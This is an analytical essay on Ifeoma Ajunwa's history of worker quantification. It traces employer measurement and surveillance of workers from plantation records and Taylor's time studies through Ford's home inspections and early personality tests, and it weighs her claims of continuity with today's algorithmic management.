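# Ifeoma Ajunwa on the History of Worker Quantification, from Taylorism to AI Management

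## What Ajunwa argues about the history of measuring workers

Worker quantification is the American legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa's term for turning a worker's output, behaviour, health and personality into data for the employer's use. Ajunwa holds a chair at Emory Law School in Atlanta, where she founded a programme on AI and the future of work. Her book *The Quantified Worker* (2023) is mainly about law, but its legal argument depends on a history of how employers have measured workers. She argues that the software employers now use to hire, watch and rate people is the latest version of a management doctrine more than a century old, and that it has taken the measuring of workers further than ever before.

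Taylorism, or scientific management, is the doctrine of the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915). His system was to study each task, set one best method and a fixed time for it, and tie pay to meeting that time. In time study, its best-known technique, an observer split a job into elementary movements and timed each with a stopwatch to set a standard. The present-day counterpart is algorithmic management, in which software does some or all of the work of hiring, directing, monitoring, rating, disciplining or dismissing workers. Ajunwa calls the automated systems that do the work of human supervisors and recruiters "mechanical managers". She also makes the continuity claim, that AI management extends older employer control rather than breaking from it, though not always in the same sense.

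### From former prisoners to hiring software

Ajunwa came to the subject through her dissertation at Columbia University, for which she interviewed people who had left prison and were looking for work. In the Reimagining the Internet podcast episode *What's the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*, she recalled that they kept telling her, "I hate computers." She first thought they lacked computer skills, since some of them had been in prison since the 1990s and had missed the arrival of the internet. When she asked further, she learned that they were complaining about hiring. They would walk into a shop or a fast-food restaurant and ask for the manager, who would tell them to apply online. They applied, with help, and heard nothing. Their re-entry programmes had taught them how to behave in an interview, but employers had set up the software to discard applications, without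 anyone reading them, if they showed a gap in employment or a ticked box for a conviction or, in some cases, even an arrest.

This starting point influenced her later history, which gives considerable space to how employers decide who is fit to work. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker*, she estimated that about three chapters of the book deal with automated hiring.

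### The 2017 article and its reviewer

The book also grew out of an article on surveillance, which Ajunwa began while a graduate student and research intern at Microsoft Research. *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz, 2017) opens with an incident at the *Daily Telegraph* in London. In January 2016, the newspaper's journalists found small black boxes under their desks that registered motion and heat. Management said the boxes were there to help save energy. Staff anger and union pressure got them removed, but nobody in the public debate suggested that the newspaper had broken a law.

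The article then traces how the obstacles to employer surveillance disappeared. American employers hired Pinkerton detectives from the 1850s to infiltrate unions and watch suspect workers, and Henry Ford sent investigators into his workers' homes. Neither could watch everyone all the time, because human observers were expensive and needed rest. Location tracking, phone apps and cheap genetic testing removed that limit. Unions had been another check, but by the article's figures they covered only 11.1 per cent of American workers by 2016. The law could also have been a check, but Ajunwa and her co-authors found no federal statute that expressly limits employer surveillance. They outlined three possible statutes, including a ban on surveillance outside the workplace that workers could not waive. They also saw a change in the character of surveillance, as workers now help collect data on themselves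 through wellness programmes and productivity apps that employers present as being for the workers' own good.

Taylor plays a small part in *Limitless Worker Surveillance*, and may have been a late addition. The abstract of the draft (Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz, 2016) goes straight from the Pinkertons to the closed-circuit cameras of the 1990s; the published abstract adds Taylorism and Fordism. In the body of the article, Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz use Taylor mainly as a contrast. They reject the view that "work science", the use of data analysis to guide hiring and promotion, is "merely another iteration" of the old study of efficiency. They argue that Taylorism broke down the task, whereas the new discipline focuses on the individual worker, whom management tries to master or, preferably, to induce to master herself. Six years later Ajunwa used the word "iteration" for her own position.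 The two statements are compatible, since the 2017 objection is mainly to the word "merely", but her emphasis had moved towards continuity.

Matt Bodie reviewed the article in November 2017 for Jotwell, an online journal where legal academics write about recent work they admire. He called it an important contribution. His one substantial objection was that the authors spend little time on why surveillance is fundamentally a problem, because they "assume that sustained and continuous observation is noxious and enervating".

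The objection is partly fair. Ajunwa and colleagues do list harms to workers, including injuries among people chasing electronic targets, stress, UPS delivery drivers breaking safety rules to keep up, and pressure on long-distance truckers to skip mandated breaks. They also warn that employers can use private information to discriminate. But the injuries and skipped breaks come from the targets at least as much as from the watching, and an employer could reduce many of them by lowering the targets without removing the sensors. Ajunwa and colleagues simply assert in their conclusion that diminished privacy is "a harm in and of itself". This gap affects the history as well as the legal argument, because if they assume that every increase in watching is harmful, they can only describe a history of increased watching as a decline.

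Ajunwa's later work contains at least two replies, though neither is addressed to Bodie. In one, she told Reimagining the Internet that, according to research, surveillance reduces workers' autonomy and makes them less creative, and so sometimes less productive. She named no study there, and the 2017 article gives a contrary example. Within four years of fitting its trucks with about two hundred sensors, UPS was handling 1.4 million more packages a day with a thousand fewer drivers. Both may be true, since delivering parcels is not creative work, but an argument based on productivity has to be made separately for each kind of job.

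Her other reply is about personhood. She told Hendrix that quantification has gone so far that one risks seeing the worker as a set of numbers and no longer as a full person. This argument does not depend on output, and it comes closer to what Bodie asked for. In the book she supports it with the method of the philosopher John Rawls, which leads her to ask who loses from a new technology and to judge it from the position of the worst-off. Her position may have softened since 2017, however. Kumar (2024), in *Ajunwa's The Quantified Worker*, reads her as opposed to large-scale data collection only where it encroaches on the rights of workers and minorities, and in the book she looks forward to unions using their members' data in bargaining. That is hard to reconcile with the view that lost privacy is a harm regardless of its consequences.

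### The book and the wording of its thesis

Ajunwa describes *The Quantified Worker*, which took about six years with interruptions, as a synthesis of her research. Kwan (2024) outlines its four parts and twelve chapters for law librarians in *Book Review*. Part I, *The Ideology of Worker Quantification* (2023), contains most of the general history and runs from page 7 to page 72 of a book of more than 450 pages. One of its two chapters covers the rise of scientific management, and the other, *Socio-Legal Responses to Scientific Management*, covers the reactions of law and labour. Part II discusses each of the mechanical managers, from hiring platforms and personality tests to wellness programmes and health monitoring during the Covid-19 pandemic. Part III covers wearable devices and race, and Part IV covers ethics and regulation. The later chapters also include some history. For instance,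 the chapter on video interviews compares the software analysis of faces with phrenology, the discredited reading of character from the skull.

Kwan compares the book with Brishen Rogers's *Data and Democracy at Work*, which came out the same year and also discusses Taylorism. Rogers, also a law professor, is more theoretical and focuses on how technology helps to dominate the working class, while Ajunwa says more about race and disability.

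In the published extract from *The Quantified Worker*, Ajunwa writes that the quantification of workers "is not new". She calls it as old as the valuation of Roman slaves or the counting of cotton picked by enslaved Africans in the Americas. But she says American workers are now quantified to a degree "hitherto unknown in history", and that AI has brought "a new era in the workplace". In her account, this era is different because machine-learning systems now make decisions about workers, and because employers turn intangibles such as behaviour and genetic predisposition into numbers they use to manage risk and profit.

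Ajunwa herself uses the word "iteration", in both speech and writing. The book's introduction presents worker quantification as the most recent iteration of scientific management. Scientific management quantified the job task. In the summary on her website, Ajunwa writes that today's workforce science, "as an iteration of scientific management, goes far beyond that". It adds the worker's health, mental state and social behaviour, and measures all of them at the same time.

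These claims don't contradict each other, since a new version of something can exceed the old one, but her dates are hard to reconcile. She told Hendrix that the focus has now moved beyond the task to the worker's own behaviour and health. But when the host of Reimagining the Internet asked her whether the present is more of the same, she said that Taylor had looked at the job task and that the focus began to shift to the worker with Ford. If Ford had already turned to the whole person in the 1910s, attention to the whole person cannot be what makes the AI era new. The difference must then be in how much employers measure, how constantly they do it, and how far software makes the decisions. The book's reference to the "manner" and "degree" of quantification allows that reading.

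Ajunwa dates quantification back to Rome in her introduction but derives it from Taylorism in Chapter 1. She probably means that counting workers is ancient, while the doctrine of doing so systematically is modern. If so, the plantation ledger is an earlier example of the same kind of practice, and it remains to be shown that Taylor took anything from it.

Where Ajunwa's book and her interviews differ, the book is more reliable. In the transcript of the Hendrix interview, she calls Taylor "Francis" and places him at the start of the nineteenth century, decades before his birth. These are slips of speech or transcription, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact wording of an interview.

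### Technology, ideology and law

Ajunwa attributes the growth of worker quantification to three causes. She discusses technology most fully. She told Hendrix that Taylor had to follow each worker around with a clipboard and pen, and could not see how they slept or what they ate. A phone app can track a worker everywhere without a break. She has also described a bandwagon effect. She told Reimagining the Internet that once a monitoring tool exists, firms feel they must use it or fall behind, often without asking whether it will raise productivity.

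Ajunwa uses ideology as well as technology to explain why employers extended monitoring beyond the workplace. Employers could have confined the same devices to working hours, but she argues that monitoring spread because of a belief that work has no bounds and may follow people home or on holiday. On her website she says that the impulse to quantify workers comes partly from ideologies older than the technology. "Ideology" in her account therefore includes both an old wish to control or perfect workers and what she presents as a present-day belief in boundless work. The old wish supports a story of continuity, although the belief in boundless work, if it is recent, is a change.

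Law is the remaining cause, and Ajunwa discussed it in the interview only when Hendrix asked. She said that American law has largely been friendly to employers, that workers in Europe have more say in how their workplaces run, and that anyone can be an employer but only people who meet certain criteria have an employee's rights. The book also calls for rethinking the traditional deference to employers. The 2017 article had already explained that most American employment is "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss a worker without giving a cause, so workers asked to consent to monitoring have little real power to refuse. This part of her account is becoming outdated, at least in one state. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, reported in October that California had recently passed four laws on automation at work, the first of their kind.

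In the podcast she gave a further explanation, a breakdown of trust between employers and workers, but she has developed it less fully.

### What "continuity" can mean

Labour historians are familiar with arguments of this sort. *Introduction to the Review Dossier on The Digital Factory* reports that in 2003 some theorists of the information revolution expected an epochal change in capitalism, while others stressed continuity. Ajunwa holds both views. Whether she can do so consistently depends on what has continued, and her writing supports at least three answers. Today's methods of measuring workers may descend from earlier ones, resemble them, or serve the same purpose.

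Descent means that people passed a method on, as when a pupil learned it from a teacher, a consultant sold it to a new client, or a software firm built an old manual into its product. Ajunwa's words "iteration" and "evolution" suggest this meaning, as does her remark that Ford brought a modified scientific management into his factories. This version of the claim is the hardest to support, because it requires documents that connect each user of the method to the next.

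Showing that two methods are alike takes less evidence than showing that one came from the other. Methods may work alike without any borrowing, as in Ajunwa's comparison of facial analysis with phrenology. Such comparisons can be illuminating, but a modern tool may resemble several older ones. *Taylorism, the European Science of Work, and the Quantified Self at Work* examines how two consultancies, VoloMetrix and Humanyze, promoted the analysis of data from workplace sensors. It likens their approach to the European Science of Work, a school that used findings from physiology to soften Taylor's rigid picture of the labouring body, and that employers welcomed as a way to dampen militancy. If that comparison is right, Taylor's stopwatch may not be the older tool that sensor badges most resemble.

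One version of continuity is a shared purpose, meaning that employers in different periods wanted control over workers and used whatever means they had. The book's introduction suggests this when it describes worker quantification as preoccupied with control and not merely with profit. So does Ajunwa's remark to Reimagining the Internet about "continuity there in terms of ideology", by which she meant an ideal of the perfectly fit worker that, in her view, links the eugenics movement to today's wellness programmes. This version can be true even if the techniques changed completely. It is also the easiest version to assert, since nearly all supervision involves some control. To make it more than a truism, one has to show that employers in each period wanted control for its own sake, or at least more control than output, cost or safety would explain.

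## Plantation records, private detectives and Taylor's time study, to 1915

Ajunwa's two oldest precedents involve different kinds of measurement. Buyers of Roman slaves valued the whole person, and Roman market law required sellers to declare a slave's diseases and any habit of running away. Plantation overseers weighed the cotton that enslaved people picked to measure a day's output. Slaveholders therefore assessed both the person and the work long before Taylor was born, so it is hard to tell this history as a steady shift from measuring work to measuring people.

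### Plantation accounts

The cotton records are the closer precedent for scientific management. Caitlin Rosenthal, a historian who had worked for the consultancy McKinsey, studied plantation bookkeeping in *Accounting for Slavery* (2018). In a passage quoted in Hikaayat's *Slave masters early practitioners of scientific management*, she writes that planters tracked the daily tasks of hundreds and sometimes thousands of people, "all with an eye to maximizing profits". Planters also used the records to punish people. *The Violent Efficacy Of The Whip*, an essay that draws on the historian Edward Baptist, describes how enslaved people were whipped for falling short when their cotton was weighed at the end of the day.

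Taylor's system also set a daily quota, recorded each worker's output and penalised those who fell short. The penalties were much less severe than on plantations. His labourers lost a bonus or their place in the gang, and they were free to leave.

It is harder to establish whether Taylor took anything from the planters. An article in the magazine Logic suggests that their methods could have reached him through the English mathematician Charles Babbage. His book on manufactures, published a year before Britain moved to abolish slavery in the West Indies, praised methods of dividing and supervising labour that had roots on the plantation. Babbage wrote before Taylor, but that does not show that Taylor learned from him. Rosenthal is more cautious and says she is not telling an origins story, but she points out that Henry Gantt, one of Taylor's closest associates, came from a slaveholding family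 in Maryland.

Taylor described a different origin for his methods. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) wrote that there was "absolutely nothing new in the task idea", and compared it to a teacher setting a class a definite lesson. He hired a young graduate to search the English, German and French literature for earlier research on fatigue, and the graduate found experiments by physiologists and engineers. Taylor also knew of the comparison with slavery and rejected it. He wrote that his labourers saw their bosses as friends and not as slave drivers, for which he used a racist phrase. He may have borrowed from the planters without acknowledging it, most likely through Gantt, but the evidence that his methods resembled theirs is much stronger than the evidence that he got them from the planters.

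### Pinkerton detectives and Homestead

Ajunwa and colleagues begin their history with the Pinkerton agency, whose detectives reported to employers on union members but did not time anyone.

In 1892 Henry Clay Frick, who ran the Carnegie steelworks at Homestead, Pennsylvania, locked out the union and hired an armed force of about 300 Pinkertons to take back the plant. They arrived by barge on 6 July, and at least seven workers and three Pinkertons died in the battle that followed. Homestead shows how far an employer would go for control, but it is weak evidence for a history of quantification. It is linked to measurement because the dispute arose from Frick's attempt to cut what skilled men earned per ton of steel. Taylor was already involved in a similar but quieter dispute over piece rates.

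### Soldiering and the stopwatch

Taylor came from a wealthy Philadelphia family. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship*, he passed the Harvard entrance examination but became an apprentice patternmaker in 1874. He joined the Midvale Steel Company in 1878 and soon became a gang boss. By his account, the machinists had agreed among themselves to work at about a third of a good day's pace. He dismissed men, cut their wages and trained replacements, and they broke their machines and blamed him for driving the machines too hard. After about three years, output had risen, in many cases to double, but he found the life hardly worth living.

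The men were "soldiering", or deliberately working slowly. Taylor thought some of this was natural laziness, but he blamed most of it on how employers paid. An employer had a fixed idea of what a workman should earn in a day. If piecework took a man above that sum, the employer cut the price per piece, and the man then worked harder for the same money. Workers therefore hid how fast they could do a job. Taylor admitted to his friends in the shop that in their place he would do the same.

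His remedy was for management to find out the proper time for itself. The steps for a simple trade were these:

1. Find ten or fifteen men, preferably in different firms and regions, who are especially skilful at the job.
2. Record the exact series of elementary motions each man makes, and the tools he uses.
3. Time each motion with a stopwatch and pick the quickest way of doing it.
4. Remove every false, slow or useless motion.
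5. Join the quickest motions and best tools into one series, which becomes the standard until someone finds a better one.

A worker's tools could matter as much as his motions. At Bethlehem Steel, Taylor's assistants varied the load on the shovel over several weeks and found that a good man moved the most material per day when each shovelful weighed about 21 pounds. Labourers had been using their own shovels, which held about 30 pounds of ore but less than 4 pounds of slippery fine coal. The company then built a tool room and issued eight to ten kinds of shovel.

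The standard became a daily task, which specialists in a machine shop's planning room wrote on an instruction card at least a day ahead. One chose the cutting tools and speeds, another worked out the motions for setting up the job, and a third used the time-study records to set a time for each element. Because Taylor expected many workmen to ignore the card, he replaced the single foreman with eight "functional" foremen, each responsible for one aspect of the work, such as speed, repairs or discipline.

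### Paying for the task

Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, held that workmen could have the high wages they wanted while employers had the low labour cost they wanted. His 1895 paper *A Piece-Rate System* gives an example of how the differential piece rate could achieve this. Machinists had been turning four or five steel forgings a day at 50 cents each. After a time study, Taylor set the task at ten. A man who finished ten received 35 cents for each, or $3.50, while one who finished nine received only 25 cents for each, or $2.25.

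The tenth forging was therefore worth $1.25 to the machinist. If he missed it, he took home less than the $2.50 he used to earn for making five. If he made it, he earned 40 per cent more than before for twice the output, and the company's wage cost per forging fell from 50 cents to 35. The scheme removed the old reason for soldiering provided that the employer never cut the rate, but it did not bind him to maintain it.

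### Pig iron at Bethlehem

Taylor's best-known case comes from Bethlehem, where labourers carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank and dropped them into railway cars. According to Taylor, a gang of about 75 men had been loading 12½ long tons (of 2,240 pounds) per man per day, and his study showed that a first-class man should load 47 to 48. He offered the task first to a labourer he called Schmidt. A man with a watch told him when to lift, walk and rest, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons.

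| | Old system | Task work |
|---|---|---|
| Pig iron: long tons per man per day | 12½ | 47½ |
| Pig iron: daily pay | $1.15 | $1.85 |
| Pig iron: wages per ton | 9.2 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Yard labour: long tons per man per day | 16 | 59 |
| Yard labour: daily pay | $1.15 | $1.88 |
| Yard labour: cost per ton | 7.2 cents | 3.3 cents |

The pay figures for pig iron are consistent, since 47½ tons at 3.9 cents a ton comes to $1.85. Pay rose by about 60 per cent, while output increased nearly fourfold.

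The yard figures are less convincing. Taylor says the 3.3 cents a ton covers the planning office, the tool room, all the supervisors and the labourers. But wages of $1.88 for 59 tons already come to almost 3.2 cents a ton. Across the 140 or so men left in the yard, the remainder is roughly nine dollars a day, about the pay of five labourers. It is hard to see how that covered the clerks, teachers and tool-room men he describes.

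The larger doubt is about the standard itself, which Taylor presented as the product of a law of fatigue. His colleague Carl Barth had found the law by plotting years of data. Under this law, a man handling 92-pound pigs of iron could be under load for only 43 per cent of the day (42 per cent in a footnote).

Snow, in *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, gives a different origin. On 13 March 1899 two of Taylor's assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, had ten fast workers load iron at top speed. At that rate, each man would have loaded more than 75 tons in a full day. The assistants knew nobody could keep this up, so they took off 40 per cent for rest, which left about 45 tons. They had no measurements to justify 40 per cent rather than 55 or 60, so the figure was the sort of rule of thumb that Taylor said science would replace.

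Snow is openly hostile to Taylor, but Taylor's own footnote also raises doubts. In it he allows 252 minutes a day under load for 1,156 pigs, or 0.218 of a minute for each. He also gives an average carry of 36 feet and a walking speed of 0.006 of a minute per foot, which makes 0.216 of a minute. That leaves about a tenth of a second to pick up a 92-pound bar and drop it. Taylor says that many of the men ran once they reached the plank. They may have, but the figures still do not "check up exactly" at the pace he gives, though he claims they do.

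Accounts of how the worker was chosen also differ. Taylor wrote that managers watched the gang for three or four days, picked four men, looked into their histories and chose one. Snow reports that the Hungarian loaders whom the assistants had first studied refused to work by the ton, and that the company fired them. The fired men then pressed other loaders to refuse. Seven men outside their circle agreed to try, five turned up, and only one was both able and willing to carry on. He was Henry Noll, whom Taylor called Schmidt. Noll may well have been unusually strong, but he was chosen in large part because other men had refused or been fired.

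### The case for Taylor

Ferleger and Lavallee (2015), in *Taylor's World Revisited*, think historians and management textbook writers have misread Taylor. In their view, he wanted to end the conflict between labour and capital. Efficient work would produce a surplus large enough for both sides to share, and workers would give high effort for high pay. They point out that some of his bosses at Midvale could not see why he wanted to pay more, and that many managers elsewhere disliked the higher wages and the power his system gave engineers. Citing the historian David Noble, they say only two firms, Tabor and Link-Belt, ever introduced the whole system.

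This fairly corrects the picture of Taylor as simply wanting to squeeze labour, and the Bethlehem pay rises support it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about control, because Ferleger and Lavallee accept that the system depended on management taking full charge of production. Taylor's idea of cooperation left workers no part in setting the terms. When a member of the federal Commission on Industrial Relations asked him in 1914 whether a worker had a voice in deciding his premium, he replied, as Snow recounts, that "the worker had no voice in that".

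The adoption figure also matters for Ajunwa's argument because, if almost nobody installed the full system, later employers inherited only pieces of it, chiefly the stopwatch and the standard time, often without the higher pay. Taylor warned that adopting the mechanism without the philosophy would end in disaster for managers.

### What the Gilbreths added

Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor who had studied bricklaying in his youth, cared more about which motions a worker made than about how long they took. He put the bricks and mortar on an adjustable scaffold so the bricklayer no longer had to stoop, had a labourer sort the bricks beforehand, and taught men to pick up a brick with one hand while taking mortar with the other. By Taylor's account, this reduced the motions per brick from eighteen to five and, on one factory wall, raised the rate from 120 bricks an hour to 350. From about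 1912, Frank and his wife Lillian, who trained as a psychologist, filmed workers beside a clock. An analyst could replay the film and break the movements down further than a stopwatch allowed.

### Watertown and Congress

Until 1910 few people outside engineering had heard of Taylor. That autumn the lawyer Louis Brandeis opposed an increase in railway freight rates before the Interstate Commerce Commission. According to the history *Scientific Management*, the railways argued that wages made up nearly half their operating costs and had risen by five to eight per cent that spring. Brandeis replied that they could save the money through scientific management, and newspapers repeated the figure of a million dollars a day in savings.

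In *Principles*, published the next year, Taylor wrote that men working under his system had never gone on strike. In August 1911 moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, walked out for about a week after an expert timed one of them with a stopwatch. The House of Representatives set up a special committee, which held hearings from October 1911 to February 1912 and questioned Taylor for four days that January. The committee recommended no legislation. In 1914 Taylor replied that strikers elsewhere had not been under his full system, but Snow reports that the Commission on Industrial Relations found strikes at several workplaces under scientific management.

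The unions kept up the pressure, and in March 1915 Congress barred the use of money in the army and navy spending bills to pay for timing government employees' work with a stopwatch, or for premiums and bonuses on top of wages. Congress renewed the ban until 1949. It never applied to private employers, who ran most of the factories where engineers were then timing workers. Still, it was an early American law that directly limited the measurement of workers, and workers won it by objecting to the stopwatch itself as well as to the pay.

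### Did Taylor measure the task or the worker?

Taylor's written rules do not support Ajunwa's remark to Reimagining the Internet that his focus was "on the job task itself, not on the worker". The second of the four duties Taylor gave managers was to select workmen scientifically and then train them. In the pig-iron story, the managers inquired into the "character, habits, and the ambition" of four men and learned that one of them, Schmidt, trotted home after work, was building himself a house and was careful with money. Taylor also wrote that only about one man in eight in the gang was physically capable of the task, and that the right man for it would be as stupid as an ox.

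Taylor also describes a factory that made steel balls for bicycle bearings, where about 120 young women inspected the balls for flaws. His colleague Sanford Thompson decided that the job needed a low "personal coefficient", the psychologists' term for the time between seeing a signal and acting on it. The company laid off inspectors who lacked it, including many of the most intelligent, hardest working and most trustworthy. Taylor does not say whether Thompson tested them with the laboratory instrument or judged by eye, but Thompson was selecting for a quality of the worker, not of the task.

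The managers kept close records of the remaining inspectors, measuring each woman's output as often as once an hour. They also slipped in batches with a known number of bad balls to check the inspectors' honesty. At Bethlehem, each yard labourer collected a slip every morning with his work and earnings from the day before written on it. The slip was yellow if he had not completed his set task.

Taylor also had views on how workers ought to live. He reported that a pay rise of up to 60 per cent made labourers thriftier and more sober, while a much larger one made many of them shiftless and dissipated. He gave this as his reason for not matching a higher piece rate that a Pittsburgh firm had offered his men. An inquiry into the yard labourers found that only two of the 140 were "said to be drinking men".

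In *The Psychology of Management*, Lillian Gilbreth (1914) came close to stating the reverse of Ajunwa's formula. She wrote that scientific management had shown that the emphasis in successful management "lies on the _man_, not on the _work_". She meant mainly that managers should fit equipment and methods to the worker, but she also discussed records of workers' initiative and good behaviour.

Ajunwa's distinction still has some merit. Taylor started from the task, and by a "first-class" man he meant one well suited to a particular job. A man who failed at loading pig iron might be first-class at something else, and Taylor says the company gave almost all of the rejected loaders other work. He asked about drinking because he thought a steady drinker could not keep up the pace. Unlike Ford later, he did not send anyone into workers' homes. Taylor's account of selecting the pig-iron loaders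 may also be largely invented, given what happened to the Hungarian loaders. If so, it is evidence of what he thought managers should do, not of what they did.

Ajunwa could more accurately say that Taylor assessed workers as far as he thought the task required. On that reading, testing workers for fitness was part of scientific management from the beginning, and the shift she dates to Ford widened the reasons for examining them. This strengthens her case for continuity, particularly for hiring tests, but weakens her contrast between an old science of the task and a new science of the person.

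## Ford's home inspections, personality tests and health screening, 1913 to the 1980s

Henry Ford made nearly half of a labourer's pay depend on how the labourer lived at home. Taylor had asked about drinking and thrift, but he paid his men for the pig iron they loaded. Ford also collected far more information about workers' private lives than Taylor had. These differences are central to Ajunwa's history.

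### The Sociological Department

The Ford Motor Company set up its Sociological Department in 1913 to promote workers' welfare. It enlarged the department in January 1914, when it announced minimum pay of five dollars a day. Loizides and Sonnad (2004), in *Fordist Applied Research in the Era of the Five-Dollar Day*, reconstruct the department's work from company papers. The basic wage stayed at about $2.70 a day. The other $2.30 was a "share of profits", which a worker received only if the department approved of his habits.

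Men aged 22 and over could qualify if they were thrifty and sober and, if married, looked after their families. Younger men, and women of any age, had to be the sole support of dependants. The company later relaxed these rules, and by October 1916 women over 22 could qualify on their habits alone.

John R. Lee, who ran the department, began with about 100 investigators, all Ford employees. They visited workers' homes, often with interpreters, and asked workers, relatives and neighbours whether a man drank, what he did in the evenings and whether he saved. They checked the answers against bank statements, rent receipts and marriage certificates, and noted the state of the rooms and furniture. Lee worried about reliability and warned his staff that a house might look worse on a Monday morning, after Sunday's revelry, than on a Tuesday.

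The department put each worker into one of four classes: those already settled in thrifty habits, those who had never had the chance to be thrifty but were willing, those who had qualified but whose character seemed doubtful, and those who did not qualify. Almost all of Ford's "white American" workers were in the first class, and investigators rarely visited them again. Most of the later visits were to recent immigrants from southern and eastern Europe.

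Samuel Marquis, who took over the department from Lee, told a meeting of bankers how a worker who lost his share could recover the money. A man who reformed within 30 days got back the whole month's money. After 60 days he got 75 per cent, after 90 days 60 per cent, and after five months 25 per cent. If he had not reformed by six months, the company told him to find work elsewhere. On a six-day week, a man on the minimum who took five months would have lost about $225 out of $300.

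The inspections mattered most to the lowest-paid workers. On the scale Ford published in November 1914, a man earning 80 cents an hour received a profit share of 7½ cents, bringing his pay to $7.00 for an eight-hour day. About 9 per cent of his pay depended on his conduct at home, compared with 46 per cent for a man on the minimum.

About 60 per cent of workers qualified in the first quarter of 1914, 87 per cent by the end of the year and about 90 per cent by 1916. Some of them had presumably changed their habits, but the department had also changed its methods. In the spring of 1914, Lee told his investigators to look for men's good points instead of their faults. He also promised them better interpreters, because he believed that translation mistakes had deprived many men of their share.

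Ajunwa told Reimagining the Internet that Ford's "detectives" followed workers on their days off to see whether they were gambling. This better describes the 1920s, by which time Ford had largely replaced home visits with "spotters" who watched workers in secret. The investigators of 1914 carried photographic passes and visited workers' homes openly.

Ajunwa also says that Ford wanted to create the ideal American, not just raise productivity. There is good evidence for this. Marquis insisted that a man's efficiency and length of service did not affect whether he received a share. A firm that wanted only a steadier workforce could have tied the extra money to attendance. But Ford also had a serious turnover problem, and he boasted that output in the motor assembly department rose from 85 units an hour to 105 after the plan began. Lee also told investigators to keep "agitators" out of the profit-sharing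 plan. Loizides and Sonnad conclude that the company meant the research to serve its own interests, however sincerely its managers believed in improving people. Ford seems to have wanted both control and output, and to have thought that employing sober men with clean houses would help him get both.

### What the Dodge brothers sued over

Ajunwa cites a lawsuit as further evidence of Ford's motives. She is right that shareholders sued him for caring too little about profits, but she also says they sued him for being too focused on "his social engineering project".

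John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 per cent of the company, sued in 1916. According to *Introduction to Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Kawaguchi, 2014), they objected to withheld dividends and to Ford's plan to spend the money on an enormous new plant. Home inspections were not part of their complaint. In court, the brothers' lawyer questioned Ford about a newspaper interview in which he had said that the company should not make "such awful profits" on its cars. Ford replied that the company was "organized to do as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned". In the interview, he had described that good as cheaper cars and more jobs.

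The trial judge ordered a dividend and blocked the plant. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court also ordered a dividend but let Ford build the plant. Lawyers still cite the case for the principle that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. Ford testified that profit was not his only aim, which supports Ajunwa a little, but the case is not evidence that shareholders objected to his interest in how workers lived.

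### Tests of temperament

Home visits were slow and expensive, and workers resented them, while printed questionnaires were much cheaper. According to *Psychological Tests in Business*, an early guide for employers, the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg made the first influential proposal in 1913 for using tests in industry, and large-scale testing began in American army camps in 1917 and 1918.

Robert Woodworth designed the first formal personality inventory, the Personal Data Sheet of 1917, to help the army identify soldiers likely to break down under bombardment. It was a list of yes-or-no questions about nervous symptoms, and the score was the number of answers that suggested trouble. Psychologists soon produced similar tests for industry.

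Ajunwa cites a history of early personality testing by the psychologists Robert Gibby and Michael Zickar, subtitled "an obsession with adjustment". Test-makers and managers wanted to screen out "maladjusted" applicants, who they thought would cause disturbances at work, and paid little attention to other traits that might have predicted performance better.

"Maladjusted" was a vague word. Grant Mongin, writing in the journal *Labor History*, quotes a 1947 definition by the researcher Natalie Davidson, who described an emotional imbalance shown by deviation from "the accepted norms of the group". By that definition, whether a worker was maladjusted depended on the group. A union organiser might count as maladjusted in a factory without a union, as might a worker who refused to join the union in a strongly unionised one.

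The Humm-Wadsworth Temperament Scale, published in 1935, was one of the most successful of these tests. Doncaster Humm, a psychologist who had studied the inheritance of mental disorders, created it with Guy Wadsworth, a personnel executive at a Californian gas company. *Pegs that Fit*, a Second World War article in Time, reports that workers had 45 minutes to answer 318 questions, including whether they liked blind dates and whether they thought traffic policemen had the right attitude to motorists. Humm turned the answers into a "profile" of traits such as self-control, drive, truculence and a tendency to daydream. He thought too much self-control was as bad as too little. He matched profiles to jobs and believed, for example, that tough men made the best welders.

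By then about two million people had taken the test, 350,000 of them at the aircraft maker Lockheed. Lockheed said the test had given it the lowest labour turnover of any Californian aircraft firm, and added that the company had had no serious labour disputes. Its figures include no comparison with similar workers hired without the test. Time also reports that Humm once predicted which seven of 60 trainees at a United Airlines school would fail, and was right about all seven. That is impressive if true, but the article calls it his "most spectacular" success and gives no record of his other predictions.

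### Did employers use the tests against unions?

The boast about labour disputes suggests that some customers wanted the test to screen out union agitators. Lussier (2013), in *Temperament at work*, links the scale's success to the labour law of 1935, which stopped managers from asking workers directly about their union sympathies and using the answers in personnel decisions. Lussier found that psychologists and executives equated maladjusted workers with union agitators and political radicals, which made a test for maladjustment attractive. Mongin goes further and argues that managers, alarmed by the reforms of the 1930s, developed personality tests to find the least politically active workers.

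The dates support Lussier's version. By Mongin's own account, factory managers were introducing the tests from 1924, more than ten years before the law. Humm and Wadsworth published their scale in the year Congress passed the law, so they had probably designed most of it earlier. They said they began by studying 350 unsatisfactory employees and found that 80 per cent had failed because of temperament rather than lack of skill. The law better explains why the tests sold than why psychologists invented them. Showing how often a low score kept out a union supporter would require personnel files.

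Mongin also argues that managers trained in Taylor's methods added psychology to them to control workers more efficiently. This contradicts the usual view that personnel managers broke with Taylorism by taking an interest in workers' feelings. Mongin notes that in the 1930s and 1940s Standard Oil was a client of Bedaux, a consultancy that sold a version of Taylorism. This shared client supports the claim that personality testing descended from Taylorism, though the evidence would be stronger if Bedaux had supplied the tests. If Mongin is right, the same managers connect Taylor's methods to personality testing, and the link Ajunwa draws between the two is more than a resemblance.

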